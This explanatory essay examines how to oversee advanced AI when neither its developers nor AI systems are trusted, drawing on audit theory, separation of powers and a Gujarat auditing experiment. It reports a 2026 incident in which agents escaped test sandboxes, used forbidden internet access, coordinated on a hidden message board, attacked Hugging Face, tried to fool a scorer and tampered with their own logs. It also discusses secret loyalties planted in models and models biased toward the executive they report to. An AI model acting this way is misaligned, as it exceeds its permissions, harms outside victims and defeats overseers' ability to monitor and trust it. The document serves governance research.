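# Oversight of advanced AI when neither its developers nor the AI systems are trusted

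## Why oversight might trust no single party

Oversight of advanced AI means checking what AI companies build and how they use it, and being able to stop them when a check finds something dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others train the most capable models. People inside and outside these companies worry that criminals will misuse the models, that a small group will use them to take power, or that the models will pursue aims nobody gave them and escape human control.

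Most plans for managing these risks rely on either the developer or AI systems to do the checking. In some plans, the developer tests its own models, judges whether they are safe and tells the public what it found. In others, AI systems do much of the supervising, because people cannot read everything that thousands of fast-working models produce. These systems could in principle monitor the company's staff too. The first kind of plan fails if the developer lies or blunders, and the second fails if the AI checkers miss things or are dishonest, in the limited sense that their reports do not match what they found.

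Both kinds of plan deal with a model's weights, training, evaluation and internal deployment, and with the safety case for using it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights, so anyone who can alter its data can alter the model. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Much of that work now goes to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence usually comes from evaluations that the developer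 ran.

### Where each kind of plan breaks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, describes companies supervising themselves as "grading their own homework" and notes the practice's "checkered track record in many industries". Self-supervision can fail even if nobody lies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on. Staff under that pressure have a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. If the company's leaders did decide to lie, they would be well placed to do so, since the company runs the tests, keeps the records and chooses what to publish.

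The first reason to use AI to supervise AI is that agents produce more work than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected the companies' own figures, which show that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. People read about 50 of those, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. People still make the large decisions, such as whether to release a model, but Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

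The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* makes the best argument for relying on AI checkers even when AI systems are not trusted, because its approach does not require trusting any one model. If many different models propose plans, criticise them and audit the results, a deception has to get past all of them. Collusion becomes harder when there are more checkers, when they are less alike and can communicate less, and when a single defector can expose the scheme. The argument is sound but incomplete, because somebody has to pick the models, keep them apart and act on the criticism, and inside a company that is the developer. The essay partly acknowledges this, noting that guaranteed good behaviour from AI would not make anyone safe if the people deploying it were incompetent or malicious.

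AI systems that check other AI systems are also hard to check. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and behaving differently. Pistillo and colleagues cite standard evaluations that failed to tell production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. They fear a cycle in which a misaligned agent helps train its successor, spoils the tests that would have caught the misalignment, and so passes it on.

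A more ordinary bias, toward whoever a model reports to, may also matter. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models from different companies whether a fictional firm should cut an investment. In two of the three decisions they tested, a cut would raise short-term earnings and so the chance that the chief executive earned a $250,000 bonus. The researchers told every model to be objective and varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Models reporting to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when projected earnings fell just short of the bonus target than when they just cleared it. For models reporting to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points.

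The evidence for that 3.8-point gap is weak (one-sided p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no significant shift. A follow-up gives firmer support. With the model still reporting to the chief executive, the shift was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to a colleague. The effect is modest, and most of the models tested were small. Still, the shift appeared without anyone asking for favouritism, which is a concern for a company whose AI monitors report to its management.

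### Secret loyalties

The developer and the model can fail together as well as separately, and a secret loyalty is the clearest example. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines this as a case where somebody has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed it. The loyalty may affect the model's behavior only in one narrow situation, or the model may judge for itself when and how to help that actor.

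In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain why this could matter for more than one company. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and it has been a real safeguard that some refuse. AI systems able to do the same work could remove that safeguard. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems openly loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the strongest systems.

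Suppose a few executives at a developer had a model trained to be loyal to them. The company's test results go to those executives. Its AI monitors may run on the same model, or on a successor that the model helped to build. The executives can vouch for the model to an employee who suspects it, and the model could hide evidence from an employee who uses it to search the records for wrongdoing by the executives.

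The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists company leaders and states as its top suspects. Senior people can access the training systems and get around monitoring, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. States can recruit insiders. *AI Integrity* (2026) sorts the parties who might tamper with a model into states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI. It says insiders and misaligned AI would both use direct internal access to training systems and data. Oversight that guards this access does not need to determine which of the two is the threat.

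The evidence that someone could plant a secret loyalty in an AI is much better than any evidence that an executive has done so. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this can happen without anyone planning it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests from the outside mostly missed a loyalty planted in small models, while a check of the training data caught it.

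### Distrust as a design assumption

A bank that counts every cashier's till at closing time does so to avoid relying on its own judgment of who is honest, not because it thinks its cashiers are thieves. Honest cashiers benefit too, because the count clears them when money goes missing.

A designer of oversight can likewise start by distrusting AI developers, before knowing anything about the people involved. Rosenbacke and colleagues presume good faith at the companies and fault the arrangement, in which the powers to build, check and stop AI belong to different parties and nothing connects them. Even a developer with excellent leaders may replace them or lose its safety team, and its next model will not be the one that passed last year's tests.

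Designers of oversight work with trust assumptions, which specify who must be honest and competent for a given check to work. A safety case works only if the people who gathered the evidence reported it honestly and the model behaved in the tests as it does elsewhere. If the same party appears in every check's trust assumption, the arrangement depends on a single trusted party, whose failure alone would defeat it. For example, five audits that all draw on the same doctored records give no more protection than one.

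No arrangement helps if every party lies at once, because someone has to read the findings and someone has to act on them. The realistic aim is that if any one party fails, the others can still notice and respond. Even that takes money and time, and it spreads sensitive information among more people, any of whom might leak it.

Parties fail in different ways, only some of which involve bad faith. Error is an honest mistake. Neglect is the failure to carry out a required check. Deception is deliberately misleading others. Capture happens when a checker comes to serve the party it checks, through money, friendship or dependence. Collusion is secret cooperation between parties who are supposed to check each other.

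| Party | Ways it could fail |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | Hide a bad result; starve safety work under commercial pressure; plant a loyalty in a model |
| Insiders (staff and contractors) | Misread a warning; steal weights; tamper with training out of ideology, for a grudge or for a foreign state |
| Models | Miss problems when acting as monitors; behave well only under test; coordinate with other models |
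| Auditors | Lack the skill or access to see a fault; soften findings for a client who pays |
| Governments | Lack technical staff; go easy on companies they depend on; use oversight powers to gain control of the models |

Auditors and governments are in the table because an overseer can fail like anyone else, and so needs checks of its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, several of these failures happened together at OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and ran them as agents in isolated environments without the safeguards used in its public products. Agents escaped those environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

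The trouble had started about two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, on May 8 an agent in a training run tried to get around the block on internet access, and on May 12 another left a note where other agents could find it. Such notes grew into a message board that nobody at the company had intended. By May 26 agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw the message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access but did not understand what it meant.

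On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff said the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. Responders found a serious compromise the next day and took the service offline, but the incident response leaders still did not know how much the agents' communication mattered. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents set up a new board on July 8.

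The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13, and the company's security team detected the intrusion on its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not say whose. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about separate activity on OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on July 20. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure.

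OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

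The outside investigators also corrected OpenAI's July statement, which said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. They found that the models could already produce passing answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They also found that the models had put a large effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. But the investigators' remit covered only July 7 to July 13, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of May and June, when staff saw the signs and let the runs continue.

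Part of what went wrong was that the monitors that read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as OpenAI acknowledged in a passage quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of its corporate restructuring. The campaign adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the board's safety committee heard about the earlier escapes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts, and that Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

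The events on record can be explained without anyone at OpenAI having lied. The check on June 27 failed because it depended on a few on-call staff, who did not recognize what an alert meant. Hugging Face's detection did not depend on OpenAI's people or models, but it did depend on the victim being a technically strong company that was watching its own systems. A bank or a hospital might have noticed much later. Audits, vetoes, shared keys and every other oversight mechanism can be compared in the same way, by asking who must still be honest, competent and attentive for the mechanism to work.

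## Dividing the powers to build, check and stop

Hugging Face's security team caught what OpenAI's staff had missed, but nobody had planned for the team to act as a check. Political theorists have worked since the eighteenth century on how to build such checks deliberately, and they started by asking which powers one person or group should never hold together.

### Separation is not the same as a check

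In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu divided the powers of government into making laws, carrying out public decisions and judging individual cases. He thought that people with power tend to push it as far as they can, so a constitution has to set one power against another. Rulers who both make and execute the laws can write tyrannical ones in order to enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary control over anyone on trial.

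Dividing powers among several bodies does little if members of the same group run them all. Venice had separate bodies to legislate, govern and judge, but the same class of nobles staffed all three, and Montesquieu considered them "almost one and the same power". An AI developer could easily repeat this arrangement with a safety committee, a release committee and an internal audit team whose members all report to one chief executive and own shares in the company.

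Separation means only that different people hold different powers, whereas a check lets one of them inspect, delay or cancel what another does. Montesquieu distinguished the power of "resolving", which allows its holder to make a decision or amend someone else's, from the power of "rejecting", which allows its holder only to annul a decision. He wanted the king to be able to reject laws but not make them, so that the legislature could not strip the crown of its powers. A safety board with the power of rejecting could refuse a release but could not order one or take over the company's research.

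Forty years later, opponents of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed the three powers together. James Madison, one of its main defenders, replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788) that Montesquieu had never asked for complete separation. Montesquieu admired the English constitution, which let the king veto laws and appoint judges, and objected only to the same person or group holding the whole of two powers. Madison also reviewed the American state constitutions and found that none kept the branches entirely apart, including those with clauses declaring them separate.

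In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison went further, arguing that offices will not stay separate for long unless each has some control over the others. He called written limits "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution declared its branches separate, but judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had often decided disputes that belonged to the courts and was increasingly directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official review found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed.

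Madison chose these two cases while campaigning for the Constitution, so they do not prove much, and he conceded that the war explained some of what happened in Pennsylvania. But the mechanism is believable. Officials seldom resist whoever controls their pay, whatever their formal powers. A company policy that gives the safety team the final word on releases is a parchment barrier if the chief executive sets the team's bonuses and can rewrite the policy.

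In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposed giving each office-holder both the means to resist the others, such as a veto, and a personal motive to do so. The motive comes from tying officials' ambitions to the powers of their office, so that they defend those powers as they would their careers. Members of one branch should therefore have little say in appointing or paying members of another. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them. By the same reasoning, an overseer whom a developer picks but cannot dismiss might still become independent of the developer.

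Madison had doubts about giving a weak office an absolute veto. The office might fail to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He preferred to give the weaker office an ally inside the stronger one. A head of safety who can block a release but has no allies on the board is in a similar position to the weak office with a veto.

### When dividing power makes things worse

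The economists Persson, Roland and Tabellini formally model the argument in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, one that cannot specify what officials must do in every situation and so leaves them room to abuse their power. The threat of losing the next election only partly restrains them. Dividing power between an executive and a legislature helps voters if the two have conflicting interests and neither can set policy without the other's agreement.

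A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an official controls a public budget of 100 a year. The official can steal all of it now and lose office, or steal a smaller amount, r, every year and stay. If the official values next year's money at 90% of this year's, stealing r every year is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r and so on, or 10r in total. Staying is worthwhile only if 10r is at least 100, so r must be at least 10. Voters who can only dismiss the official therefore have to tolerate losing 10 a year.

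If two officials can draw on the same budget without each other's consent, each could take whatever the other leaves. Each will therefore hold back only if 10r is at least 100 − r, which makes r about 9. The voters then lose about 18 a year, nearly twice as much as before power was divided. In a companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), the same economists warn that separation can be harmful when it creates a "common pool" problem of this kind.

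Suppose instead that one official sets the total the pair may take and the other decides who gets it. The first has no reason to raise the total, because the second would pocket the increase and both would lose their jobs. Voters can then hold the theft well below 10. But if the two secretly agree to split the money, they act like a single official again and the loss returns to 10.

Persson and colleagues also find that well-designed checks help voters get information, because a body that stands to lose from another's deception has a reason to expose it.

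For AI, the common-pool case is a practical danger. Suppose a developer gave a government agency its own copy of a model's weights as a safeguard. Either party could then run the model alone, so the public would face two possible misusers instead of one. Requiring both to approve each dangerous use would provide a check, as long as the company and the agency did not want the same thing. The same problem can arise inside a company if several product teams can each grant themselves exceptions to a monitoring rule, because every exception reduces the same margin of safety.

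The model depends on voters who can dismiss both bodies, but the public cannot vote out the head of an AI company. Madison also regarded dependence on the people as the main control on government and everything else as "auxiliary precautions". Unless customers, investors or legislators can impose a comparable penalty on a developer, oversight has to rely more on those precautions than either theory assumes.

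### Who holds the powers at one developer

Someone has to set the safety standard for an advanced model, train the model, assess it against the standard, approve its use, halt it if something goes wrong, and hear appeals from people who think one of those decisions was mistaken. These powers do not exactly match Montesquieu's legislative, executive and judicial powers.

Anthropic holds most of these powers itself. The company wrote its own standard, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which also sets the rules for its risk reports and for outside reviews of them. Some powers belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports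 that the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose.

| Power | Who holds it at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The company, through its own policy |
| Training | The company |
| Assessing | The company, which writes the risk reports; outside reviewers in some cases, with the Trust approving the choice |
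| Approving use | The company; also the board and the Trust when the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
| Halting | The company; governments within their own borders |
| Hearing appeals | No dedicated outside body; courts for challenges to a government's orders |

The Trust is the closest thing here to a second power. Its power is mostly to reject decisions, and it can reject an approval only in a special case, which depends on the reasoning the company gives for going ahead. Vetoes elsewhere have similar limits. The appeals row is nearly empty because no outsider yet issues the kind of order that a developer would appeal. An evaluator who thinks a release was a mistake can complain to the people who approved it, or to the public.

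Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything it did. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and cites bank supervision as its model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay, have a known set of escalating responses, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who works inside the company and has the right to publish lacks both that independence and those powers.

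### A person who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* defines control as something that identifiable people have. They must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome, and they must answer for failing to do so. The paper proposes three measures to give particular people this kind of control.

First, every consequential decision would have a named owner. Before anyone acts, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. The summary would name anyone who overrode a warning but not those who gave it, so that junior staff could object safely. The record has to cover the final release and earlier choices, such as which evaluations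 the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

AI agents would need an entry too, because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. A separate system would log what the agent did. This is a sensible precaution because OpenAI's agents had tampered with their own logs, but it works only if the agents cannot access the separate system.

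The second and most ambitious measure is an outside supervisor. A team would work inside each laboratory, funded from a pool that all the participating laboratories paid into. The team would raise concerns with a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A person who did not report to the chief executive could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

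This provides the means Madison called for, but the motive is harder to provide, because a supervisor who halts a valuable release faces immediate opposition, whereas the harm from allowing it may never come. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after the Swiss regulator had voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. They propose that the supervisor record its decisions not to act and that someone else review them. That would help, but the reviewers would also need a motive.

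Under the third measure, each laboratory would publish two times for every new generation of model: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to finish a review that the independent body has defined in advance. Checking need not be quicker than building, and a long review can still be a bad one. The measure is meant to expose "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last. The laboratory would also commit in advance to what must be finished before the next big step.

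The paper illustrates the danger with the OpenAI incident, in which about two months passed between the first signs of unauthorised activity and anyone understanding what they meant. The two published times would not have captured that delay, which occurred within the work on a single set of systems. The paper suggests also recording the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment, which may be the more useful measure.

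Companies could meet all of this with well-worded statements alone, so the paper sets a test. An answer must identify who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that somebody has either used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop can still pass if it says so. The number of stops is not a score, because frequent stops could reflect a vigilant supervisor or careless earlier work. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

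Testing a real stop is the paper's best idea, because the test is easy to run and hard to fake. Staff who rehearse a halt find out whether the person with the authority is available, whether the order reaches the machines, and whether anyone objects. But a rehearsal shows only that a stop can work when everyone expects it, and is weak evidence of whether the same person would stop a release worth billions.

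The evidence for the other measures is mostly analogy. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the keys for nuclear weapons, but says they were chosen as illustrations and that none shows the design would transfer to AI. Three of its four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The proposals require little at the outset. A laboratory could publish its decision owners, its two times and a map of who holds which power without anyone else's agreement. The outside stop would need a contract and, according to the paper, would probably need a law to bind unwilling companies.

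### AI as a fourth power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) regard some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not mean that AI is conscious or should have legal rights. A system counts as an actor if others have to adapt their behaviour to it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they cannot easily bypass it. One of their examples is a British welfare system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result, because the staff they dealt with relied on the same outputs.

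The four actors can each hold five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, recognised authority and physical force. AI's power is most obvious today in the two kinds that concern information. The paper predicts that this power will spread from there, for instance when a government uses an AI system to help pick its evidence. The paper proposes that each actor check the other three, through many overlapping centres of authority instead of a single regulator. The argument is conceptual and covers only liberal democracies with market economies.

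Listing AI among the holders of power is useful for oversight because it prompts a designer to ask who can overrule a system's output, as well as who owns the system. Counting AI as a check on the other three is more doubtful. Madison wanted each branch to have "a will of its own", with as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. A developer, however, decides how its model is trained and can retrain it. If the model does what the developer trained it to do, one group is behind two of the four powers, as in Venice. If it does not, it has the kind of independence that worries people about AI. So and Imas's modest finding that models tended to favour the executive they reported to adds to this doubt. An AI system could be a better check on a developer if another party trained and ran it, but that party would then be the real check.

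### Delay and blame

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton made the classic case against dividing power, defending a single president against proposals for an executive council. He argued that one person can act quickly and keep a secret, while a council that has to agree will be slow to decide, perhaps in the middle of a war. He was more troubled that sharing power tends to "conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nomination, and the public never learned whose fault it was. Hamilton added that a small council can be more dangerous than one ruler, because an artful leader can unite its members and people watch a group less closely than an individual.

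All of this could happen at an AI company. Managers could say that the auditors had approved a model, the auditors could say that they had checked only what managers gave them, and the board could say that it had relied on both.

Hamilton also gives part of the reply in his essay, where he argues that slowness is a fault in carrying out decisions but often a virtue in making laws, because disagreement encourages careful thought. Setting a safety standard, starting a very large training run and releasing a new model are closer to lawmaking. They are infrequent and hard to reverse, so a few weeks of argument may be justified. Halting agents that have broken out of a test environment is a job for one person with the authority to act at once. A company can therefore require several approvals to start something dangerous while letting one person order it stopped.

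The Roman tribunes could block the executive as well as the legislature, and Montesquieu thought this power did "infinite mischief". His worry is a good reason to limit an outside body's power to stop to a short published list of actions, as Rosenbacke and colleagues do.

The proposal to name an owner for each decision is meant to answer the complaint about blame. At OpenAI on June 27, the on-call staff said that the run did not need to stop. A register of owners would have shown whose decision it was to let the run continue, and might have brought the question to someone senior, but it would not have told that person what the alert meant. Naming owners also has a drawback, since they may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. The proposal would therefore judge owners on whether they disclosed the evidence and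 answered warnings in writing, not on whether the decision turned out well. It accepts that some failures will never trace back to one person.

Delay is a harder problem, since a developer that waits for a supervisor may fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring the binding stops into force only once a set number of laboratories had signed up, which protects the signatories but does nothing about laboratories that refuse. To limit the delay in an emergency, they would let the supervisor order a short stop immediately, give the laboratory a right to a fast appeal, and allow only the independent body to extend the stop.

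## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Madison wanted the people who check a power not to depend on it for their appointments or salaries. Commercial auditing usually breaks this rule. The company being audited chooses the auditor, agrees on the fee, and decides each year whether to rehire the firm. Investors, regulators and the public rely on the report, but none of them is the customer. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to overlook or understate problems.

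The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts in partnerships outside its main accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, senior partners at Andersen discussed whether to drop Enron because of its accounting. They noted that the fees might grow to $100 million a year, and they kept the client.

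The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit corporation decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their audits and can fine the auditors. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it gave the job of hiring them to a committee of independent directors. Companies still pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that three former heads of the US securities regulator asked for a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, which Congress did not adopt. An American auditor still loses money by upsetting a client, but since 2002 it can also lose its licence for being too lenient, which gives it a reason to resist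 pressure from clients.

Credit ratings have a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The experiment in Gujarat

These cases suggest that payment affects what auditors report, but other explanations are possible. Duflo and colleagues tested the idea directly in a randomised experiment on factories in Gujarat, India.

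Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and smoke, and files a report with the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

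The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, they put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
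- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

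The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same engineers to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, to compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were largely made up. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but re-checks found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the re-checks found 19%. An invented reading in that band showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the limits, compared with 56% in the re-checks. The 29-point difference measures false reports of compliance.

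The new rules cut false reports by 23 points, or about 80%. Roughly 30% of plants filed no report in each year, and correcting for them reduces the cut to 19 points. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 points less often at plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. This result also counts against the view that auditors who know their clients cannot be impartial under any rules. But auditors still invented some readings under the new rules. They placed 39% of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

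About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less certain than the one about reporting. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Few additional plants got under the legal limits, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

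Honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested the new rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some weaker evidence that pay for accuracy had an effect. Auditors' reported readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began, with no such jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depended on one another. If auditors had been paid more but not re-checked, they could have taken the money and carried on as before. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors get more work if they had not been assigned at random.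 The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the engineers doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models and few organisations can audit them. Random assignment would still work with such small numbers. The lottery improved reporting because a plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one, and a rule that took both choices away from six AI companies would have the same effect. Assignments would have to last longer, because an auditor needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of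 more than a year where learning a client's affairs is expensive.

The small number of companies also threatens the auditor's independence. Standards in other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor that worked only for six equally large AI developers would get about 17% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. Many people with the right expertise own shares in a developer, used to work for one, or may hope to. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and impose waiting periods on people who move from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. It suggests giving specialists who have recently left a developer a narrow technical role under someone else's lead.

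The bigger obstacle is that AI evaluation has no universally accepted criteria like those for measuring chimney emissions in Gujarat, where engineers could put the same instrument in the same chimney and get comparable readings. How dangerous a model appears in an evaluation depends on the testers' effort and skill, so two honest auditors can get different results. This would make it risky to pay auditors for accuracy. If they earned more for agreeing with a second team, they could do well by reporting whatever they expected that team to report.

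Some claims about AI companies have definite answers that a second team could check. With access to the records, the team could find out whether a company's monitors ran on all its agents' work and whether the company followed its own release procedure. It could also repeat a published test on the same version of the model to see whether it gets the same score. These re-checks would find false reports about what a company did, but they would be much less useful for settling whether a model is safe.

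The plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming, and might have turned on their filters for the day. Models that recognise a test and behave differently create the same problem, and changing who pays the auditor will not solve it. Better incentives for auditors will also do little to change a developer's conduct unless someone acts on what they find, as the Gujarat regulator could by cutting off a factory's electricity.

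### Four levels of assurance

An independent auditor can also find more when the audit goes deeper. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors rely more on evidence they gathered themselves and less on the company's word.

The levels use three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes the weights and everything else inside the model, and grey-box access falls in between. The cost estimates below come from the paper and are very uncertain.

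| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Can detect | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with the option of turning off safety filters; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says |
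| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; safety cases; past incidents; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; records of computing use; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
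| AAL-4 | The above, plus tamper-evident logs (which reveal any later change), tests of hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

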